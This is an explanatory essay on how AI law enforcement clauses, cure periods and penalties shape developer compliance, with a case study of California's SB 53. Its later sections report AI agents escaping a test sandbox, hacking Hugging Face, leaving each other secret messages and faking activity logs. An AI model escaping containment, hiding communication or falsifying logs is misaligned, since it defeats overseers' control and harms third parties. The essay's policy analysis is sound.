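# How enforcement design shapes what AI developers do to comply

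## What an enforcement clause decides and how a developer responds to it

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) impose duties on the companies that build AI systems (developers) and often on the businesses that use them (deployers). A developer may have to publish a safety framework, which describes how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. It may also have to report serious incidents or document how its software influences decisions about loans and jobs. Each law also has an enforcement clause that sets out who can act against a violator and what the violator could lose. Because these clauses differ, two laws with nearly the same duties can give a developer very different reasons to comply.

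Legislators can choose one of three designs or combine them. Under public-only enforcement, only a government body, such as a state attorney general or an agency, may bring a case. A private right of action lets affected people or organisations sue a violator themselves. A cure period gives the violator a set time after notice to correct the violation and avoid a penalty. Texas and Colorado combine public-only enforcement with a cure period.

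### The choices in the clause

An enforcement clause specifies who may act, what triggers action, how large the penalty is, what else a court or agency can order, and whether the violator gets a chance to correct the violation. California's law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, SB 53, covers most of this in two sentences. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer owes a penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own safety framework. Only the attorney general may sue. The framework trigger is unusual because the developer writes the standard that the state enforces.

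New York's RAISE Act has the same four triggers, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also has them and adds a fifth, failure to hire a third party for a yearly audit. Both statutes expressly provide that they create no private right of action. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's statute has no such express bar and that it lets certain employees sue if the developer retaliates against them for whistleblowing.

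A legislature that allows private suits must also decide who has standing, meaning how directly a violation must affect someone before that person can sue, although courts and constitutions also limit this. It must then decide whether plaintiffs have to prove a financial loss or can collect statutory damages, a fixed sum per violation or per person. At $1,000 per person, a violation that affects 100,000 users could cost the developer $100 million.

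Complaints also matter under public enforcement. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the chapter that contains the core of the state's AI governance act (TRAIGA), gives the attorney general a special power to demand information after a consumer complains through an online form. The attorney general can then ask for high-level descriptions of a system's purpose, data and outputs, and for its performance metrics and known limitations. In the European Union, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to a national market surveillance authority, according to the text of the AI Act in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*.

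How violations are counted can matter more than the stated penalty. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Capriglione, who wrote the Texas law, reads it as allowing a separate penalty for each violation. On that reading, 100 violations that a court finds uncurable would cost between $8 million and $20 million. Colorado's law on automated decisions, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, sets a maximum of $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The EU ties its maximum fines to company size. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives the highest maximum, for prohibited practices such as certain kinds of manipulation, and the European Commission's *Article 101* gives the maximum for providers of general-purpose models.

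| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Cure period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general; state emergency agency for missing or false disclosure filings | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for filings | None |
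| Colorado SB 26-189 | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | 60 days, if the attorney general thinks a cure possible; ends in 2030 |
| Texas TRAIGA | Attorney general; licensing agencies can add sanctions | $200,000 per uncurable violation; $40,000 a day for a continuing one | 60 days, guaranteed |
| EU AI Act | National authorities; the Commission and its AI Office | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (prohibited practices); €15 million or 3% (general-purpose models), whichever is higher | No fixed period |

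Most of these clauses took effect only recently or have yet to do so. The California and Texas laws took effect in January 2026, and New York's penalties begin in January 2027. Colorado's law starts on the same date unless a pending challenge by the developer xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports. Illinois will not require frameworks and audits until 2028. The EU has postponed its duties for a large group of high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For now, predictions about how developers will respond rest mainly on theory and on older fields of law.

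### The deterrence model

Deterrence is the effect of expected penalties on conduct before anyone finds a violation. The usual model of it comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that a person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. His fellow economist George Stigler restated the idea compactly. If a violation gains the offender Y, the probability of punishment is p and the fine is f, then the expected utility of the violation is

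EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where U is the utility of a sum of money. For a firm that cares only about average profit, this reduces to Y − pf. What a firm gains by ignoring a safety duty is the cost it avoids, so it complies when the cost of compliance is below the probability of detection times the penalty. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters like a certain charge of $100, in the example that Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives.

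In this simple version, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the fine. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think probability matters more, but he found no prominent theory that explained why.

A higher chance of detection cannot always make up for a smaller penalty, because a probability cannot exceed one. New York's original law allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, and an amendment cut both by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. To keep the expected penalty the same, the attorney general would have to find violations ten times as often, which is impossible if the chance of detection was already above 10 percent.

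Detection also costs money, which Stigler treats as the decisive reason societies settle for incomplete enforcement. The budget has to pay for technical capacity, meaning the staff, skills, access and tools for judging whether a system is safe or compliant. The Colorado General Assembly gave its department of law $46,190 for the first year of the automated decision law, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. Illinois instead charges large frontier developers for the cost of administering its act.

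### One example under three designs

Suppose a law requires a safeguard that costs a developer $150,000 a year. The penalty is $1 million, as in California, and the attorney general has a 20 percent chance of finding a violation in any year. A developer that gets caught also has to install the safeguard. These figures are invented, except for the penalty.

Under public-only enforcement, ignoring the duty for a year costs 0.2 × ($1,000,000 + $150,000), or $230,000 on average. The safeguard costs $150,000, so the developer installs it.

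Suppose the law also gives users a private right of action, with the same total sum at stake. If users would notice a visible violation, perhaps a missing notice on a chatbot, half the time, independently of the attorney general, the chance that somebody catches the developer rises to 1 − (0.8 × 0.5), or 60 percent. The expected cost of ignoring the duty rises to $690,000. But if the duty is to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, users cannot tell whether anyone ran the test, so their right to sue leaves the expected cost at $230,000. An employee could tell, which is one argument for the whistleblower protections in the California and Illinois laws.

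With public enforcement and a guaranteed cure, the developer waits. It installs the safeguard only if it receives a notice, and it then owes no penalty. The expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × $150,000, or $30,000.

| Design | Chance of being caught | Expected cost of ignoring the duty | Cheaper than the $150,000 safeguard? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public-only enforcement | 20% | $230,000 | No |
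| Private right of action added, visible violation | 60% | $690,000 | No |
| Private right of action added, hidden violation | 20% | $230,000 | No |
| Public enforcement with guaranteed cure | 20% | $30,000 | Yes |

The size of the penalty does not affect the cure calculation, so a fine of $100 million would give the same $30,000. Making compliance cheap does not help either. A developer that complies now is certain to bear the cost, while one that waits bears it only if it receives a notice, so waiting always has a lower expected cost unless detection is certain.

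The savings last until a notice arrives. Over five years, early compliance costs $750,000. A developer that waits, and runs the safeguard from the year it gets a notice, pays about $347,000 on average and has roughly a one-in-three chance (0.8 to the fifth power) of paying nothing. Other people bear any harm the safeguard would have prevented before the developer adopts it.

Texas comes closest to this pure case. Its attorney general may not sue if, within 60 days of notice, the developer cures the violation and sends a written statement with supporting documents and confirmation that it has made any necessary changes to its internal policies. The daily penalty of up to $40,000 for a continuing violation gives the developer a strong reason to act once a notice arrives, but no reason to act sooner. The law sets a heavier penalty, $80,000 to $200,000, for violations that a court finds uncurable.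 That penalty could still deter violations, although how much depends on which ones courts decide can be cured.

There is still a reasonable case for cure periods. Some violators do not know that they are breaking the law, and a letter fixes the problem more cheaply than a lawsuit. An attorney general can also send many letters if they are cheap enough. If the chance of a notice in the example rises from 20 to 90 percent, the developer still prefers to wait, since waiting costs $135,000, but it will probably not wait long. A cure regime can therefore produce compliance without much deterrence if the enforcer checks often and can recognise a violation. An office with 0.4 of an employee to spare probably cannot do that for many firms.

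### Reputation, court orders and repeat violations

Besides a fine, developers risk losing customers and reputation. Suppose an accident would cost a developer $20 million in lost customers, and a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of one from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The safeguard is then worth $300,000 a year to the developer, which would install it even without a law if it cost less than that. This incentive exists only if outsiders can trace the accident to the developer and care about it. Likewise, a cure notice doesn't hurt the developer's reputation if it stays confidential.

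A court order can also cost a developer far more than a fine. The Texas attorney general can ask for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. If a product earns $1 million a day, an order that takes it off the market for 30 days costs $30 million in revenue, so a 20 percent chance of that order matters far more to the developer than the same chance of a $1 million penalty. The penalty sections in California, New York and Illinois provide only for monetary penalties.

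The EU has a wider set of tools. Article 75c, which legislators added to the AI Act in 2026, lets the AI Office order certain operators to comply within a reasonable period, make their promises binding, and charge them up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover for each day they fail to comply. For a company with €10 billion in yearly turnover, that is up to about €1.4 million a day, or €41 million a month. An order to comply within a set period is something like a cure period, but the AI Office can fine the company for the original violation in the same decision, so a developer that waits for an order before complying still risks a fine.

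Rules for repeat offenders change the cure calculation from the second violation onward. Colorado's attorney general can skip the cure period for a developer that violated the law repeatedly or knowingly. In the example, a developer that has used up its free cure again compares $150,000 with $230,000, and complies. The exception for knowing violations should in principle cover a developer that deliberately waits the first time, but the attorney general has to show that the developer knew it was violating the law. With the figures above, waiting stops saving the developer money only if the attorney general can show this in at least 60 percent of the cases it detects. The Texas cure provision has no exception for repeat violations, and a developer that breaks its written statement faces only $10,000 to $12,000 per violation.

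Stigler justifies treating first offenders more lightly by arguing that they may have offended almost by accident, while a longer record gives a better estimate of someone's lasting tendency to offend. He also insists that penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence, because a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000.

The frontier laws have a version of this problem in their reporting duties. If a developer breaks its own framework and causes a serious incident, reporting the incident exposes it to a $1 million penalty for the breach. Staying silent risks two such penalties, but at a 20 percent chance of detection their expected cost is $400,000. Even if silence counted as a later violation with a $3 million penalty, as it might in New York or Illinois, the expected cost would be $800,000, still less than $1 million. Prosecutors can fix this by seeking much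 smaller penalties from developers that report, which all three statutes allow because they tie the amount to severity. Texas goes further and excuses a defendant that discovers its violation through its own testing.

### Real safeguards and visible ones

So far we have assumed that the enforcer can recognise a violation once it looks, but often it can check only documents. Suppose the real safeguard still costs $150,000 but leaves nothing for an outsider to inspect, while a published policy, a named compliance officer and a test report together cost $30,000 and do nothing for safety. The probability that the attorney general checks for the documents is still 20 percent, and the penalty for not having them is $1 million, as before.

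A developer that neither installs the real safeguard nor produces the documents faces an expected cost of about $206,000. One that installs only the safeguard pays $150,000 and still faces that $206,000, because it has no documents to show. Doing both costs $180,000, while producing the documents alone costs $30,000, so a profit-seeking developer produces only the documents. Making the penalty ten times larger increases its incentive to produce the documents but not to install the safeguard.

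Paper compliance means adopting policies, notices or audits that satisfy the wording of a law without lowering the risk it addresses. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the general logic in a 1991 paper on multitask principal-agent problems. When a worker divides effort between something the employer can measure and something it cannot, strong rewards for the measured task pull effort away from the other. Their well-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who then neglects curiosity and creative thinking. They concluded that weaker incentives can be better when an important task goes unmeasured. This matters most when the two tasks compete for the same staff and budget, as safety testing and safety paperwork may well do inside a developer.

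The sociologist Lauren Edelman reached a related view by studying employers. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how they responded to US civil rights law, which banned discrimination but said little about what compliance looked like. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which showed attention to the law while leaving managers much of their freedom. Such structures can help define what the public and the courts accept as compliance. Edelman allowed that they can also have real effects, since the people who staff them may push for change from inside. Her data track the spread of offices and rules but do not measure how much discrimination fell.

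The closest analysis for AI is *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which examines laws that make developers describe their training data. It separates three problems: the required disclosures may not match the law's goal, nobody may be able to enforce their accuracy, and accurate disclosures may still not change what developers do. Enforcing accuracy is difficult partly for technical reasons. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so outsiders who can only query the model struggle to verify what it was trained on. Querying also cannot reveal whether the people in the data consented. Shen and colleagues expect that the push to check developers' claims may have to come from data workers, vendors or consumers who know the claims are false. The paper does not measure safety practices, but a company's claim to have tested a model thoroughly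 is hard to check from outside for similar reasons.

Better access changes a developer's incentives more than bigger fines do. For the developer with documents but no safeguard, spending the extra $150,000 on a real safeguard becomes worthwhile once the enforcer has more than about a 13 percent chance of examining the safeguard itself. Legislators have two ways to raise that chance. The European Commission can fine a provider that refuses to give it access to a general-purpose model for evaluation. The Illinois General Assembly requires auditors with technical experience and no financial interest in the developer, and entitles them to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, although it may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor also checks only compliance with the act's requirements, chief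 among them a framework that the developer wrote, so a developer with an undemanding framework can pass.

### When liability works better than regulation

The designs also differ in timing. A regulator can act before anyone suffers harm, while ordinary liability makes a firm pay damages afterwards. The legal economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984).

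One factor in choosing between liability and regulation is who knows more about the risk. If firms understand the dangers and possible precautions better than a regulator does, liability has the advantage, because it lets them choose the precautions and makes them pay for the harm that results. AI developers usually know their own models best. Administrative cost also tends to favour liability, since courts deal only with harms that happen, whereas a regulator has to supervise every firm.

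Two other considerations favour regulation. A firm may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award. Suppose a developer has $500 million in assets and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $5 billion in harm. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the developer can lose at most its assets, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year and it will reject many precautions worth taking. A firm may also never be sued, because the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later, or is hard to trace to one company.

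These considerations favor liability for some AI harms and regulation for others. Liability works fairly well when a chatbot injures an identifiable user, because there is a plaintiff, a record of the conversation and a loss that a large developer can pay for. The frontier laws target catastrophic risks, which Illinois defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For the largest of these harms, no developer could pay the damages in full. Shavell's argument supports regulation there, but only if the regulator has the technical capacity to learn enough to set sensible requirements. He also thought that using liability and regulation together could work better than using either alone.

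### What would count as evidence

Risk reduction means a measurable fall in the harm, or the chance of harm, that a law is meant to prevent. Counts of fines do not measure it. If 50 of 100 developers violate the law and each has a 20 percent chance of being caught, the attorney general can expect to collect ten fines. If only ten violate it and all are caught, the count is also ten. A count of zero might mean that every developer complied or that the attorney general never investigated.

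Stigler made this complaint about the US Federal Trade Commission. In fiscal 1966 the agency inspected 12,625 plants to police the labelling of furs and textiles, and settled 213 cases, at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. It had no criterion for judging whether that was too much enforcement or too little. Colorado's attorney general will have to report yearly on the number of actions filed and completed, cure periods offered and missed, and violations judged incurable. Those numbers will measure how often developers get a second chance, but not whether fewer people suffer an unfair decision. Counts of published frameworks and completed audits have the same weakness as the $30,000 package above, since a developer can produce them without reducing the risk.

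Better evidence comes from comparing harm under the law with what would have happened without it. A researcher might compare developers or states that the law covers with similar ones that it does not, before and after it takes effect, or might use inspections that an agency assigned at random. The data on harm has to come from a source the firm does not control, and reporting practices have to stay consistent, because a new duty to report incidents will raise the number reported even if the true number falls.

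Counting harms will not show whether a law reduces catastrophic risks. If ten developers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the expected wait for one is a century, so a law that halved the risk would have no visible effect for decades. That leaves indirect evidence, namely whether outside testers whom the developer did not choose can still get past its safeguards, and whether they succeed less often than they did before the law.

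## Frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

Of the three US laws on frontier models, only California's SB 53 has applied to developers so far. In its first eleven months, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it, and OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company during a test. Two lawsuits followed in November 2026. Both captions cite a much older, more general statute, which suggests that SB 53 was poorly suited to the first serious incident after it took effect.

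### What SB 53 requires

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill also written by state senator Scott Wiener. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that SB 1047 would have required yearly third-party audits and a kill switch. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) note in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the legislature removed independent audits from SB 53 as well.

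The law uses two thresholds. A "large frontier developer" had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, and a "frontier model" took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only when a developer passes both thresholds, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models met both.

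A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The statute lists the topics the framework must cover, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply at each threshold, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models, and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. The developer decides what to promise on each topic. For example, a company covers the use of outside evaluators whether it promises outside testing before every release or explains that it decides case by case.

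The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

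Developers report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The definition is narrow:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
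- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's cap of $1 million per violation applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, so the largest penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. A developer that breaks one promise in its framework therefore risks very little money. It risks more if a court counts many separate violations, or if the finding damages its reputation.

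### Protection for employees who report

SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, tell the employee each month what they are doing about the report, and brief their directors every quarter. Skadden advised developers that they might have to revise their employment agreements and HR policies to comply.

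SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also offers no reward, whereas US securities law pays some whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. A safety researcher who reports an employer under SB 53 gets at most legal fees and a court order against retaliation. These researchers are well paid and few other companies could hire them, so many would probably rather resign quietly than report.

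New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, does not include whistleblower protections, unlike Illinois's, but New York's labour law protects employees who report dangers to public health or safety.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's act closely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline and requires large frontier developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In California, each company decides whether it has passed the thresholds, and outsiders can't easily check because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used to train a model. Registration at least gives New York a list of the companies it supervises.

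New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, and California within 15 days. The faster report helps if the state can act on it, perhaps by warning other companies vulnerable to attack by the same model. But the 72 hours start only when the developer knows of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A developer with weak monitoring finds out later and can therefore report later without missing the deadline. Both deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the legal definition.

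Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the yearly independent audits that California's legislature rejected. An auditor could check whether a developer did what it promised without waiting for a leak or an accident, and the attorney general could start from the auditor's findings. The audits also make the wording of a developer's framework more important, because an auditor can check a promise of 100 hours of outside testing much more easily than a promise of "appropriate" testing. Researchers have tested what happens when audited firms pick and pay their own auditors, in a study of pollution auditors in India.

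### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. On 10 February 2026, Nolan (2026) reported that an AI watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026).

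The watchdog, the Midas Project, argued that the framework required safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour in any model at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI disagreed, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

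To win such a case, the attorney general would first have to persuade a court that the watchdog's reading of OpenAI's document was right. If the court preferred OpenAI's reading, the state would have to show that the model could work independently for long periods, which would take technical experts and access to the model. Both steps cost the state money, and the reward is small. Nolan wrote of possible fines in the millions of dollars, but at $1 million per violation, the state would need to prove several violations to reach that amount.

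The Midas Project had read the documents closely enough to spot a possible breach, but it couldn't bring the case itself. It could only publish its findings and hope the state would act.

### Does the law reward vague frameworks?

If a developer can be penalized for breaking its own promises and nobody else sets a minimum, it has a reason to make fewer promises or word them loosely. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to get at least 200 hours of outside testing before each release, and a rival is about to launch a better model. The developer must then either delay its release to finish the tests or break the promise and risk a penalty. If it had promised "appropriate outside testing" instead, it could run 40 hours of tests and call them appropriate. A careful lawyer would choose the vaguer wording even if the company intended to run all 200 hours.

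The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports this argument, because OpenAI's defence relied partly on an ambiguity in its own document. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, and adding one would remove much of the benefit developers get from loose drafting.

Several factors counteract the incentive to avoid specific commitments. Customers and employees may prefer a developer that makes them. A developer that weakens its framework must publish a justification, which invites criticism. The maximum penalty is also so small for a company of this size that it gives developers little reason to avoid making commitments or to keep the ones they make.

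KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. The vagueness argument could explain this, but so could competition. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI had already given itself room to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

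Anthropic's behaviour fits the argument better because it separates its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. With this split, a developer can keep ambitious promises where the state can't easily enforce them and put promises that are easier to keep in the document that the law makes binding. Two months after publishing the framework, Anthropic dropped from the voluntary policy its pledge to hold back models until it had adequate safeguards. Fear of an SB 53 penalty probably doesn't explain that change, since the pledge was in the voluntary document, and the company itself pointed to its competitors.

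The incentive to be vague is real but probably modest so far. A better test would count the promises an outsider could check in each framework before and after January 2026, and compare developers that SB 53 covers with similar ones below the revenue threshold.

### An incident outside the reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

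SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack to the state. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below catastrophic. According to KQED, the law also excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

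That second reason is not clear-cut. The statute's exclusion covers an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The research nonprofit METR later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. The state would still have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and its officials evidently did not think it could.

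OpenAI had no duty to report, and that is a bigger problem than the size of the penalty. Raising the maximum from $1 million to $100 million would have changed nothing in this case. The state also lacked a good way to learn about other developers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In response to the criticism, Newsom's office said he had signed a law designed to be updated as threats evolve.

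OpenAI itself asked for such an update on 21 August, proposing to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face hack but would not obviously cover agents that attack the developer's own systems. OpenAI did separately ask for stronger protections against models that circumvent internal controls. It had opposed SB 53 before the law passed, so the proposal is a real change of position, but it also bases the new duty on an incident that was already public.

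Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argues that the bill's mandatory audits could have helped prevent it. The outside review in 2026 gives his argument some support. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An Illinois auditor could not agree to leave out whether the developer followed its framework, but a yearly audit might have come months before or after the failure.

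### The investigation and the two lawsuits

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation after the hack. At the end of September, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

Private groups sued first. On 12 November, four advocacy organisations, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They list incidents at more than one company, among them a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. They argue that the developers do not understand their own systems well enough to keep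 the public safe. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants, including Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned that harm from an AI catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can underwrite.

Bonta sued OpenAI four days later on a narrower theory. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs for weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. OpenAI had admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

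OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI has a point, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of the Hugging Face hack. If prosecutors sue the company that disclosed the most, others may decide to disclose less. But Hugging Face had already made its breach public before OpenAI came forward. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages, and that accusation is unrelated to how common the problem is.

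### Why the state turned to the Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law bans any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and the state can win by proving any one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it violates almost any other law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody can show that a particular customer relied on the false statement.

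The state could use a breach of SB 53 as part of its case through the "unlawful" ground. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, and its opening pages set out the state's case without mentioning SB 53, though the law may still play a lesser part.

Bonta had good reasons to build the case this way. The reporting duty did not apply to the hack, so the state's main remaining option under SB 53 was to prove that OpenAI broke its published framework or misled the public about it. OpenAI could then have disputed the framework's meaning, as it did over GPT-5.3-Codex. The state's claim about broken "internal policies" under the general law avoids some of that difficulty because it can cover documents and public statements outside the framework.

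The older law also offers stronger remedies. Even if the state proved a separate SB 53 violation for each of 80 incidents, it could collect at most $80 million and could not make OpenAI change how it tests models. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can issue an injunction, and the attorney general can collect up to $2,500 per violation. At that rate it takes 32,000 violations to reach $80 million, a number a court could reach quickly if it counted every misleading message or every deceived customer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

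Public nuisance is the less certain claim. A public nuisance harms or obstructs a whole community, and the classic examples are blocked roads and foul air. California courts have applied the idea much more broadly. In 2017 an appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint decades earlier and made them pay to remove it from homes. Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids, reasoning that courts should not use it to regulate products. OpenAI will probably argue much the same, and add that most of the harm the state describes, such as attacks on power grids and hospitals, has not happened. The state can reply that the break-ins have happened and that a court should not have to wait for a worse one.

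If public assurances about safety can support a fraud claim under the general law, with no $1 million cap, developers have a reason to make all their safety statements vaguer and more cautious, including those outside their frameworks. Some of that caution would be healthy, since OpenAI's critics complain that it promised more than it did.

### The public and private suits compared

| | Attorney general's suit | Advocacy groups' suit |
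| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendants | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Legal basis | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Unfair Competition Law |
| Standing | No injury needed | Must have lost money or property |
| Remedies sought | Injunction, abatement, civil penalties, surrender of profits | Injunction |
| Information before filing | Subpoenas and public sources | Public sources |

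Standing is the biggest obstacle for private plaintiffs. Until 2004 anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. The state's supreme court once let a group sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, even though the law against such sales gave private parties no right to sue. After complaints that lawyers were using the statute to extract settlements from small businesses, voters approved Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people and organisations that have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging.

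An advocacy group can still qualify. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organisation has standing if it spends its own resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided it does not spend them on the lawsuit itself. The doctors' association in that case had diverted staff time to help members deal with an insurer's policy. The four groups will need to show similar spending, perhaps hours of staff work helping people respond to attacks by AI agents. General advocacy about the dangers of AI may not be enough, and each group has to connect its spending to the conduct of the company it is suing. The statute lets Bonta, as attorney general, sue without showing an injury.

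The plaintiffs also seek different remedies. Besides an injunction, Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. They can ask a court to return money a defendant took from them, but the groups have asked only for an injunction. OpenAI therefore has much more to lose from the state's suit than from the private one, which is the only suit the other four developers face.

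To grant an injunction, a judge must decide what the developer has to do. Under the state's theory, this is fairly manageable. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its test systems properly, monitor them around the clock and report escapes, and an expert could later check whether it had. The advocacy groups make a stronger claim about the danger, which makes their remedy harder to get. They argue that no reliable method exists to control these systems. If they are right, a judge could probably order little short of stopping some of the development, and judges are reluctant to do that to an entire industry.

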